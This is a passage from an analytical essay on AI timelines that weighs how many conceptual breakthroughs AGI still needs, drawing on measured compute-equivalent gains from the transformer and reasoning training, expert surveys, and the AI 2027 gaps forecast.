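ARC-AGI-3 gives some independent support. Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize used an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. But a game is much shorter than a job. Patel's test is whether an AI video editor understands his channel after six months as well as a person would, and his saxophone example is about skills that are lost when someone tries to write them down as notes. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini project, still counted learning from experience among the missing abilities around the time of Google's 2026 developer conference, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026).

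Whether continual learning still needs a breakthrough therefore depends on how well models can learn by keeping notes. If notes eventually let them learn as well as people do, a technique that hardly anyone would rank with the transformer will have closed the gap. If not, the missing advance may be as large as Patel thought, because copies of one model could pool what each learned in a different job.

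### Trying again until it works

At a live debate before the written dialogue, an attendee compared the exchange to whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a remedy for each shortcoming Benson-Tilsen named, but he should expect more that nobody had named yet. The attendee argued that to be confident, Demski would need a general theory of intelligence that dealt with all the shortcomings in advance.

Demski replied that people trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as their budget allows, unlike people trying to keep a superintelligence safe, who may get only one attempt. Companies can find each shortcoming when they reach it, and he said they don't have to fix them all if they fix enough for AI to take over much of AI research. Benson-Tilsen expected this approach to produce systems that do more and more tasks but still aren't creative, and so can't do the science that matters.

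A dispute in the comments under the dialogue gives some idea of how well this approach works. One commenter argued that the models' main weakness was in getting things done, not in originality, and pointed out that Claude had recently tried to run a vending machine business and made decisions a high school student would have avoided. Another replied that nobody had trained it for such work and that companies soon would. Companies did train models for computer use, and the AGI Society notes that by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. That still leaves more than a quarter of the tasks undone, and Patel's own test, a week of chasing receipts and filing a small firm's taxes, is harder. He gave even odds that AI would manage it by 2028. But the gap has narrowed a good deal in a year, apparently through a familiar kind of effort.

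This works less well if the missing pieces are ideas rather than skills. Benson-Tilsen said that most people never have an idea of the required kind, and a lucky person has one. Giving researchers ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many such ideas. He doubted that AI assistants would more than double the speed of the research that leads to AGI, and he didn't think the companies were working on that research.

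Demski questioned the comparison with genius. In his experience, a programmer can make a typical algorithm ten or a hundred times faster through many small improvements, and AI researchers have the advantage that they can try something and see whether it works. He also thought the field had plenty of ideas that nobody had properly tested, which would mean that some of the missing breakthroughs may already be published. A professor's vision may take several generations of students 30 years to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, researchers could try every old proposal and combine the good ones.

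In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel mocked the plan of having AI do the discovering, comparing it to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He asked how automated researchers that can't learn as well as a child would find the learning method that has escaped people for most of a century. One commenter replied that they wouldn't need any special insight, because ordinary research would go faster. The commenter suggested that if continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, 5 to 15 of those years would remain when AI has automated nearly all coding, a few years from now. Automation might then compress the remaining work to one to three years. This assumes a fivefold speed-up. With Benson-Tilsen's twofold limit, the same work would take 2.5 to 7.5 years.

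Demski's own estimate fell when he worked through the numbers. The companies had changed their methods about once every two years, so he expected one or two more changes before AI assistants made a real difference to the pace of progress. The money for ever larger training runs would probably begin to run short around 2028. If only the scale of training changed by July 2030, with runs 568 times larger, he gave superintelligence no more than a 10% chance. An early date therefore depended mostly on whether one or two more advances like reasoning training would be enough. He wasn't sure they would be, and ended at about 30%. In effect he had arrived at Yudkowsky's range of zero to two advances, but thought they would probably not be enough by 2030.

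### A large advance that needs little work

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies what the brain can teach us about AI safety, argued in "Foom & Doom" (June 2025) that language models won't lead to AGI and that the field needs a different paradigm, closer to the way the brain learns. But he expects the core of that paradigm to be fairly simple. He guessed that once a version of it does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research. The upper figure equals 300 people working for about five weeks, if they could divide the work perfectly.

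Byrnes's advance would thus be enormous, but most of the difficulty would lie in finding its core. No one can say how difficult that is, because neuroscientists don't know how the brain learns. Benson-Tilsen cites the same ignorance to argue for a long wait. Ruthenis falls in between. He thought the missing approach might be anything from a slight change to the language model design to something completely new. Although he is a firm sceptic about language models, he wrote, "I don't think the remaining qualitative insights are many," and his rough guess was 5 to 15 years.

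In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt used a calculation to show why a brain-like method could matter so much. He estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected companies to do training runs of 10²⁷ operations before long, equal to about 3,300 lifetimes. If a program could learn as much from each operation as a person does, the computers for a vastly superhuman AI would already exist. Greenblatt was cautious in his conclusion, expecting AI to automate its own research before it learned as efficiently as the best people, or else to need much more computing than a brain to do so.

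A run that uses as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000, according to one 2025 estimate on the forum LessWrong, so a small group could afford to try many designs. This makes the search for a better design easier only if a lifetime is the right comparison. A brain starts life with whatever evolution built into it, and if researchers have to repeat part of evolution's search, they will need far more computing.

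Another LessWrong writer considered what would follow if the number in Yudkowsky's range was zero, and if it was at least one. If nothing is missing, companies will approach AGI step by step, with AI moving from the level of an intern to that of a senior developer and then a leading researcher. Progress could be fast, but it would need huge data centres, which governments can find and regulate. If something is missing, one day someone will add the last piece to systems that already know far more than any person and think much faster, so the first AGI would be superhuman in those respects from the start. It might appear within days, and governments would have little to watch for except a researcher having a good idea.

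One commenter replied that new methods seldom arrive complete. Someone first gets a poor version to work, and others improve it. Reasoning training was arguably the largest publicly known advance of its period, and OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, long before it released a product. The commenter gave about a 10% chance to a breakthrough that takes AI from well below very powerful to very powerful within a month. They gave about 40%, with a good deal of uncertainty, to a milder possibility, in which a shift in methods makes progress much faster for a while and very powerful AI appears less than a year after the shift. If the two don't overlap, that leaves about 50% for more gradual progress or other outcomes.

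Patel also expects a "broken early version" of continual learning well before a good one. He said that reasoning training looks simple in hindsight, but that it took about two years from GPT-4 to the first product that used it (the actual gap was 18 months). Byrnes could answer that methods have arrived gradually because they all improved one paradigm, which is little evidence about how a new paradigm would arrive. AI has had too few changes of paradigm to say who is right.

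A second commenter's argument suggests that the number of missing breakthroughs is less well defined than it seems, because it depends partly on how much companies can spend. Larger training runs, small refinements and breakthroughs all improve AI, so chance may decide which of them comes last. If companies can afford another thousandfold increase in computing, they may never need an idea that they would have had to find if the money had run out.

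### Where well-known researchers stand

Brockman has argued most clearly in public that nothing is missing. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, from April 2026, he said OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that "it is going to go to AGI". The AGI Society quotes him going further in a Stratechery interview before OpenAI announced Astra: "For me personally, I do think we're there." After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The society pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test.

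Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said at Google's 2026 developer conference that AGI was possible within five years, The Decoder reported. In 2025 he told interviewers that one or two more breakthroughs might be needed, which is close to Yudkowsky's guess. Vinyals said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

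Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people and that the field had returned to an age of research. He expected a system that learns like a person in 5 to 20 years. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel in October 2025 that AI agents lacked continual learning and other abilities, and that fixing this would take about a decade. Both interviews predate Astra.

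Yann LeCun disagrees most strongly. He holds that current language models aren't intelligent at all, because intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, and he is developing a different kind of system at his company, AMI Labs. The ARC-AGI-3 results should be relevant by his criterion, although his remarks in The Decoder came before them.

All of these people have something to gain from being believed. OpenAI depends on investors, Nvidia sells the chips, and LeCun and Sutskever raise money on the claim that the leading companies have missed something. Benson-Tilsen has no product to sell, but he opened the dialogue by saying that people who work on AI risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years, so a long wait would support his argument too. Vinyals's statement is more credible than most because he helps run one of the leading language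 model projects, yet says it can't yet do two of the things the sceptics say are missing.

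## How large were past breakthroughs when measured?

Demski and Benson-Tilsen argued about whether the missing ideas are as hard to find as past ones, but they didn't quantify any of the past ones. Other researchers have tried to, mostly for language models. They usually measure an advance by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's computing power would have to grow to match the new method's performance.

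### Turning an advance into computing power

To measure the gain from a new method, researchers train several models with the old method and several with the new one, using more computing power for each successive model, and score them all on the same test. Then they choose a score that both methods reached and divide the computing power the old method needed by the amount the new one needed. If the old method needed 300 units and the new one 100, the gain is 3.

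This makes it possible to compare techniques that otherwise have little in common. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) looked at ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser. They estimated from existing results that most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computing power would have, and that some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have.

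Language models are usually tested by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text they have not seen. Loss falls roughly as a power of the computing power *C* used in training, leaving aside the part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. Suppose that loss is *A* × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵ under the old method and *A* × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶ under the new one, with the same constant *A*. To match the new method's loss at *C*, the old method needs computing power *C′*, where *C′*⁻⁰·⁰⁵ = *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶, so *C′* = *C*¹·². The gain is therefore *C′*/*C* = *C*⁰·².

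| Computing power, new method | Loss, as a share of *A* | Computing power the old method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁵ | 0.50 | 10⁶ | 10 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.25 | 10¹² | 100 |

So an advance can be scale-dependent, meaning that its size depends on how much computing power is used. A researcher who tries this one on a small computer sees no benefit, while a company with a large data centre sees a hundredfold gain. If the new method had changed only the constant *A* and not the exponent, the gain would have been the same in every row.

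The gain is also undefined if the old method stops improving before it matches the new one, because no amount of computing power will bring it level. Even a finite gain doesn't show whether the old method could have reached the same result in practice. Suppose the largest computer anyone can afford provides 10¹¹ units. The old method then can't reach the bottom row of the table, so the new method makes a previously unattainable result possible with a gain of only 100. On a test that the old method could easily have passed, a gain of 100 just saves money. The first case meets the usual definition of a breakthrough more clearly than the second, although the gain is the same in both.

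Loss also misses improvements that change what a model is useful for, such as training on human feedback.

### An argument about translation

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, tried to find something to bet on. Christiano expected AI to progress mainly through larger budgets and many small improvements. He said he would be surprised if one clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on computing, and that smaller jumps would surprise him as the field grew. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have exceeded that fourfold threshold in the year it came out.

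Christiano used the translation results in the original 2017 paper to estimate a gain of about 100x for English to German and about 10x for English to French. These numbers were larger than he had expected, so Yudkowsky advised him to have somebody check them.

A reader then calculated the transformer's speedup and got anywhere from none to more than 300 times, depending on the method. The reader thought every version of the calculation had obvious problems, and all of them showed a huge gap between French and German translation. The transformer paper, "Attention Is All You Need", compared finished systems, many of them built by other teams, rather than older designs trained at a range of sizes. Estimating the speedup therefore requires guessing how the older designs would have improved with more computing power, and the answer depends heavily on that guess. The reader also wondered whether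 combining several models into one system, a common practice at the time, helped the older designs more than enlarging a single model did. If so, the comparison would change again.

Christiano accepted that giant gains from the transformer would count against his view, though he considered the transformer one data point among many. He also expected future jumps to be smaller, while Yudkowsky expected more jumps as large as the transformer.

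In the same 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky thought AGI needed at least one more big insight and perhaps two to four. Asked whether the transformer was a big insight, he said it was hard to give history's verdict. He did count learning how to train deep networks without the training signal exploding or fading as it passes through the layers, and he knew of nothing as large since. So what he counted as a big insight was larger than the transformer. If we take both this estimate and his later guess of "zero to two" literally, the amount he thought was missing fell a good deal in less than two years, even though the two ranges overlap.

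### What 231 models show

The 2021 calculation used a handful of systems. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of text it learned from and the year it appeared. They concluded that the computing power needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

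From 2014 to 2023, this trend would amount to a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They also attributed only 5 to 40% of the improvement in performance to better methods, and the rest to larger models and datasets.

They estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. By this estimate, it was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress. Because gains multiply, its share should be computed with logarithms, and log 7 divided by log 20,000 is about 20% of the progress in methods.

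That estimate is less informative than it seems because the formula assumes that a transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion, about 4.6%, however large the training run. The gain therefore hardly grows with scale, from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵. If the transformer's advantage does grow, this formula can't show it. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas whose exponents could change over time, and these predicted the data nearly as well. The data therefore could not settle the question, and the researchers wrote that experiments are a better way to measure a single advance.

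Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, has since described a further problem with it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The study assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated, and Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

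### Rebuilding the old designs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one part at a time for an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same loss. It needed 1.87 times as much when they moved the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range back to its older position. It needed 1.44 times as much with an older way of encoding word order, and 1.17 times as much with an older version of the function inside each artificial neuron. The choice of schedule for slowing down learning during training made less than 5% difference.

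These gains also overlap. Several changes separate a modern transformer from one resembling the 2017 original, and their individual gains multiply to a factor of 3.55. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed all the changes at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. They compared reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Anyone who combines separately measured gains is likely to count some of the progress twice.

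The team then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard design for language before 2017, reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The two designs improved at different rates, as in the worked example. The part of the loss that a model can remove fell as *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷ for the LSTM and *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁹³ for the transformer. The gain was 7.9 at about 10¹⁵ operations and 29 at about 3 × 10¹⁶. With these exponents, every thousandfold increase in computing power multiplies the gain by about 15.

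Extending the lines to the computing power of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM, made up of three factors:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
- 3.7 from a correction, which DeepMind published in 2022, to the rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text
- 2.6 from everything else they counted, including a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models that they took from other papers

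The transformer accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the first two items together account for 88%. The second item is larger than all the remaining items combined, though few people would call it a breakthrough, since DeepMind mostly corrected a rule that OpenAI had derived from models that were too small.

The exact figures are uncertain. The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the line by a factor of about 100,000, which Ho called "heroically extrapolating" when he reviewed an earlier version. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would be 485, and if it were 25% larger, 35,860, even with the lines fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers but hardly any time on scaling up LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow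 the gap.

The finding that a few advances account for most of the gain is more robust, because it held in all the variations the team tried, though it depends on which advances are scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies that put the gain from mixture-of-experts models at 7 and at 20, growing with scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2. The higher figures would add mixture-of-experts to the list as a third large advance, but still well short of the transformer. The commenter who included both among his seven advances was therefore counting advances of unequal size, at least by this measure.

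Estimates of the transformer's size now look like this:

| Who estimated it | What they compared | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The reader who checked the 2017 results | Translation into French and German | None to over 300 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation into French, against a 2014 design | 61 |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, against a mix of other designs | 7.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured | A modern transformer and a plain LSTM, at 10¹⁵ operations | 7.9 |
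| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | The same, at the scale of 2017 | 77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | An early transformer and a plain LSTM, at the scale of 2023 | 352 |

Ho and colleagues quote the figure that Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published in 2020. Gundlach and colleagues credit Ho's study with an estimate of 60, apparently because they mistook the quoted figure for the study's own. Anyone who cites the size of the transformer's improvement should specify which row they mean.

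### Better text

These studies don't separate the effects of better methods and better training data very well. Ho and colleagues could not tell the two apart, and Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested them separately. It trained models on different combinations of public model-building recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. It scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because comparing loss is not meaningful when the training text differs.

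Newer text gave a gain of 12.0 over the period, and newer recipes gave 3.7. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the 3.7 leaves out the switch to transformers, the change that contributes most to Gundlach's total. The two results therefore fit together reasonably well, with methods contributing one very large improvement and then fairly little, at least in small models.

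The large gain from newer text also fits Millidge's view that better data explains part of recent progress. Ho found the usual estimates suspicious for a related reason. His best guess for recent progress is a gain of about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, a tenfold yearly gain would compound to about a millionfold. But the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain that, and he thinks better data and scale-dependent advances probably account for most of the gain.

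Patel warns against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. He and Han think it mainly helped by making larger training runs possible. As a network grows, training can become unstable, run out of memory, or become too slow to be feasible. Experiments with small models won't detect the benefit of newer designs, because older methods still work at that size. The relative importance of data and design may also differ in frontier models, which are much larger than the ones Patel and Han trained. They suspect that careful selection of text matters less for a large model, which has room to learn from mediocre text as well.

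### A few large steps or many small ones?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that progress is not unusually "lumpy". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he explained why this matters for forecasts. Suppose the average wait for AI is 200 years. If AI arrives in a single leap at an unpredictable time, it has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year. If it needs a great many small steps, it will take close to 200 years and almost certainly won't arrive next year.

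His evidence came mostly from outside AI. He said that the most cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of all citations, and that this pattern is much the same in every academic field. Since about 1800, the speed and efficiency of the best locomotive have risen in steps, but the largest steps made up little of the total gain. Big ideas also need many small ones before they work, which spreads out their effect. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but he thought it was no larger than other lumps in the previous 70 years of computing.

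Citations are weak evidence here because they show how many researchers used a paper, not how much the technology improved. Hanson's locomotive example is more relevant. He also said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance might change his mind.

The transformer is the obvious candidate for a large breakthrough. In a comment on the 2021 exchange, one reader argued that LSTMs with more than 100 million parameters hardly existed because they gained so little from growing further. The reader thought that without the transformer, OpenAI would have spent millions on a giant LSTM, been disappointed by the results, and stopped. Christiano answered that nobody can observe what other researchers would have found instead. LSTMs with attention, which lets a network draw on relevant earlier words, were already popular by 2017, and the transformer kept the attention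 and removed the LSTM.

Christiano's point affects how to read the figure of 352. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM that would have been available in 2012, without attention, as their comparison, so they attribute the gains from at least two steps to the transformer. Christiano and Yudkowsky had faced the same difficulty when discussing how deep networks came to be trainable. Yudkowsky called it one big insight, while Christiano saw an accumulation of small ones from different laboratories. They agreed on the history, and Yudkowsky conceded that it was not much evidence for either view.

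Older networks already followed scaling laws, which is a second reason someone might say there was no jump. Hestness and colleagues reported such regularities in 2017, before anyone trained a large transformer on text, and Ho and colleagues note that networks like the LSTM follow them too. Enlarging a network was therefore already a sensible plan, but it may not have gone as far, because a network can improve predictably and still improve too slowly to be worth the money. At the scale of 2023, a company would have needed hundreds of times more computing power to get the same result from LSTMs, if Gundlach's lines hold that far. The largest LSTM in those experiments had about 20 million parameters, so we can't tell from them whether the design would have stalled at 100 million, as the reader believed. If it would have, the true multiple is higher than 352.

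Scale-dependence also explains how one large advance could look like smooth progress. Laboratories could not get the transformer's full benefit in 2017 because they lacked the computing power. As their computing budgets grew about fourfold each year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew too. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a series of modern transformers trained on ever larger budgets would appear to gain 63% a year relative to LSTMs, without any new discovery. The series would show no progress relative to an ordinary transformer of the same scale.

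A steady trend like Ho's halving every eight months could therefore come from many small discoveries or from one large discovery and a growing budget. Forethought calculated how much growing budgets contributed, using figures through 2025 from the earlier version of Gundlach's paper. With growing budgets, the gain since 2017 was about 21,400-fold, doubling every seven months. With computing power held at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain was 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of it came from the transformer. Even if performance rises smoothly, as Hanson claims, he may be wrong that the ideas behind it are mostly small.

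### Reasoning training

Researchers have measured the most recent large advance, the change from conventional to reasoning models, much less thoroughly. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that it was equivalent to a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. That estimate doesn't count the cost of running the models, which is far higher for reasoning models.

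Forethought thinks reasoning training was probably the largest single leap of the past few years, but calls its dependence on scale deeply uncertain. Weak models rarely earn a reward, and small models also stop improving much earlier than large ones. This suggests that the gain grows with scale, so a single figure of 10 may be as incomplete as a single figure for the transformer. A clean experiment would be hard to design because reasoning training comes after several other stages, each of which affects the result. Its main benefit may also be that models do better on problems unlike those they practised on, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

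If the tenfold estimate is roughly right, it counts against Christiano's 2021 expectation that even a fourfold jump from a clever idea would soon be very surprising. But he limited this to ideas that take little work to find compared with everything the field had already put into the problem, and it isn't clear that reasoning training was such an idea.

The estimate also bears on whether reasoning training counts as one of Yudkowsky's two possible breakthroughs. It does by Ho's figure of 7.2 for the transformer, but by Gundlach's figure of 352, it would take about two and a half advances the size of reasoning training to equal one transformer. The comparison is rough either way, because the transformer figures are based on how well models predict text, while the reasoning estimate is based on how well they solve problems.

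## Can the remaining distance be read off progress so far?

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much a past advance was worth, but not how far AI still has to go. Estimating that requires someone to judge the whole distance. Robin Hanson, the economist who doubts that a few large advances explain most progress, asked experts to do so.

### Asking what share is done

Hanson did AI research from 1985 to 1993. After a conference in 2012, he guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that his old speciality, the use of probability in AI, had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Until 2017 he kept asking experts he met at talks and workshops how far their own subfields had come in twenty years. He wanted them to judge their subfield as people had conceived it at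 the start of that period, because in hindsight anyone can define an area in which progress was great.

If a subfield covers 5% of the distance in 20 years, then at that rate the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, leaving 380 to go. The same calculation gives very different remaining times for Hanson's other answers.

| Subfield | Who answered, and when | Covered in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
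|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | 0 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

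AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares the roughly 15 answers Hanson collected with a 2016 survey in which machine learning researchers said how much of the distance to human level their subfield had covered since they joined it. The comparison assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

| Whose answers | Responses | Median years left, from 2020 |
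|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

The figure of 372 is less precise than it looks. An answer of 5% in 2012 implies 380 more years, and eight of them had passed by 2020, which leaves 372. An answer of 10%, just as round a number, would give 172.

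Much of the difference between the surveys seems to come from how long people had been in their subfield. Suppose two researchers agree that their subfield covered 5% of the distance between 1996 and 2011, and another 20% between 2011 and 2016 as deep learning took hold. The one who joined in 1996 has seen an average of 1.25 percentage points a year and, with 75 points to go, expects to wait 60 years. The one who joined in 2011 has seen four points a year and expects to wait 19.

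Which of them is right depends on whether the recent pace lasts. Two thirds of the respondents in 2016 thought progress in their subfield was accelerating, which supports the newcomer's view. But newcomers may overrate the advances they witnessed.

Experience doesn't explain everything, since the answers of the eight veterans in the 2016 survey still implied 142 years. But eight people are too few for a close comparison, and Hanson had asked about areas the 2016 survey did not cover, such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. Within the 2016 survey, people who gave their area as machine learning or deep learning in general implied 32 years, while people who named something narrower, such as robotics, implied 44. This is odd, because a broad area should take at least as long as the narrower ones within it. Perhaps respondents were reporting how fast progress felt rather than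 estimating the distance left.

When asked directly for a date with even odds, respondents to the 2016 survey gave a median of 2056, the same year that the extrapolation gives. This agreement is not confirmation, because both answers came from the same survey and other wordings of the question gave other dates.

### What a rate per year leaves out

Extrapolating by calendar year treats time as the cause of progress. In the two decades before Hanson began asking, the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. If progress continues at the same rate only because computing power keeps growing that fast, then 372 more years of progress would require 18.6 more thousandfold increases, or about 10⁵⁶ times as much computing power.

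Critics of Hanson's estimate did a more careful version of the calculation, using the growth of the world economy and the falling price of computing, and found that the computing available for a training run would grow by a factor of 10⁵³. Starting from the roughly 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3, that would allow a run of 10⁷⁶ operations, far more than the evolution of human brains took and more than known physics permits. The critics concluded that the percentages can't be a steady measure of progress, and that the last part of the distance will go much faster than the first.

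Savings work this way. Someone who starts with $1,000 and earns 10% a year has about $100,000 after 48 years, a tenth of the way to a million. She will reach the million in another 24 years, but Hanson's method would predict another 435. People may well misjudge how close a mind is to human level in the same way. Few would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities at 90% of human level, yet chimpanzees appeared only in the last 1% of the time evolution took to produce us.

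The objection is weaker if the field lacks ideas rather than computers, since a larger machine doesn't help researchers who don't know what to run on it. Hanson can't easily use that defence, because he has suggested that better hardware lets researchers try better algorithms. The shorter estimates also have a resource problem, because companies can't keep increasing the computing power of their largest training runs tenfold a year for 30 years. A pace measured during the boom may therefore not last until 2056.

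In about 2023, Paul Christiano compared Hanson's oldest answers with what had happened in the ten years since. An OpenAI model solved nine of the ten letter-string puzzles he tried from Mitchell's work on analogy. Cardie's 20% for language seemed far too low to him as a guide to the decade that followed, because he found it hard to write down a language task on which models were still worse than people. In computer-assisted training, where Wendy Hall had reported 1% in twenty years, he suspected that the past ten had brought much more than 5%. He skipped knowledge representation because he didn't know what progress there would mean, and he wasn't sure whether the answer on early vision was about machines or about understanding people. The test wasn't blind, since Christiano had objected to the method years before and judged the answers himself, but the errors he found in language are too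 large to be explained by bias against the method.

At Cardie's rate, language processing would have advanced another 13 points by 2026, to a third of the way to human level. But the translation and question-answering problems of 1993 are now well over a third solved. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models built to predict text now often complete very large software engineering (SWE) jobs when the results are easy to check.

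Robotic grasping is a better case for Hanson. Dollar's rate implies less than 0.6 of a percentage point of progress between 2014 and 2026. That is surely too little, but the calculation leaves out the acceleration that Dollar also reported to Hanson. Christiano thought it hard to argue that the subfield had moved less than 10% in a decade, and suspected that robots in simulation were already about level with people. But real robots still had not caught up with human hands by December 2025, as Patel's laundry-folding example shows.

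The method did worst where a breakthrough occurred. In 2016, one year before the transformer, Kautz estimated that language research had covered 10% of the distance in twenty years, which would leave 180 years. He could not have foreseen the transformer from his twenty years of experience. A language researcher today might say that her subfield had covered 80% of the distance in twenty years, which would leave five. The estimate would have fallen by 175 years even if no one had identified any of the missing ideas.

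### Listing the gaps

Forecasters can instead list what is missing and estimate how long each item will take. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, did this for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. They forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, rather than AGI. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer.

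Their preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. A model "saturates" the benchmark when it scores 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person could score with eight hours per task. The best model in April 2025 scored roughly 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past record scores, and it reached 1.5 in 2026.

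A system that saturates RE-Bench would still fall short of a superhuman coder, so AI 2027's "Timelines Forecast" lists the remaining gaps in order, each with a harder milestone than the last. It estimates how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
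| Tasks that take a person about a month, with clear tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the middle estimates | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

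Some of these estimates come from data, but the reasoning is often loose. For large codebases, Lifland guessed that the jump was like a fourfold increase in size, which is two doublings at about three months each. He then halved the result because nothing else about the task gets harder at that stage. For work without tests, he guessed three ranges and asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine them. It gave 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him.

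A simulation then draws a value for every gap and adds them up, thousands of times. Lifland and Jurkovic set a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps, so when one is hard the others tend to be hard too. This makes very early and very late dates more likely than if the gaps were independent, because an unexpectedly hard gap is less often offset by an easy one. They also have research speed up in the simulation as AI starts to help with it, and subtract a little time because companies have better models than they release.

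In April 2025, Lifland's median from this method was December 2028, with an 80% range from 2025 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. In May, Lifland moved his median to March 2030, mainly to allow for diminishing returns to research.

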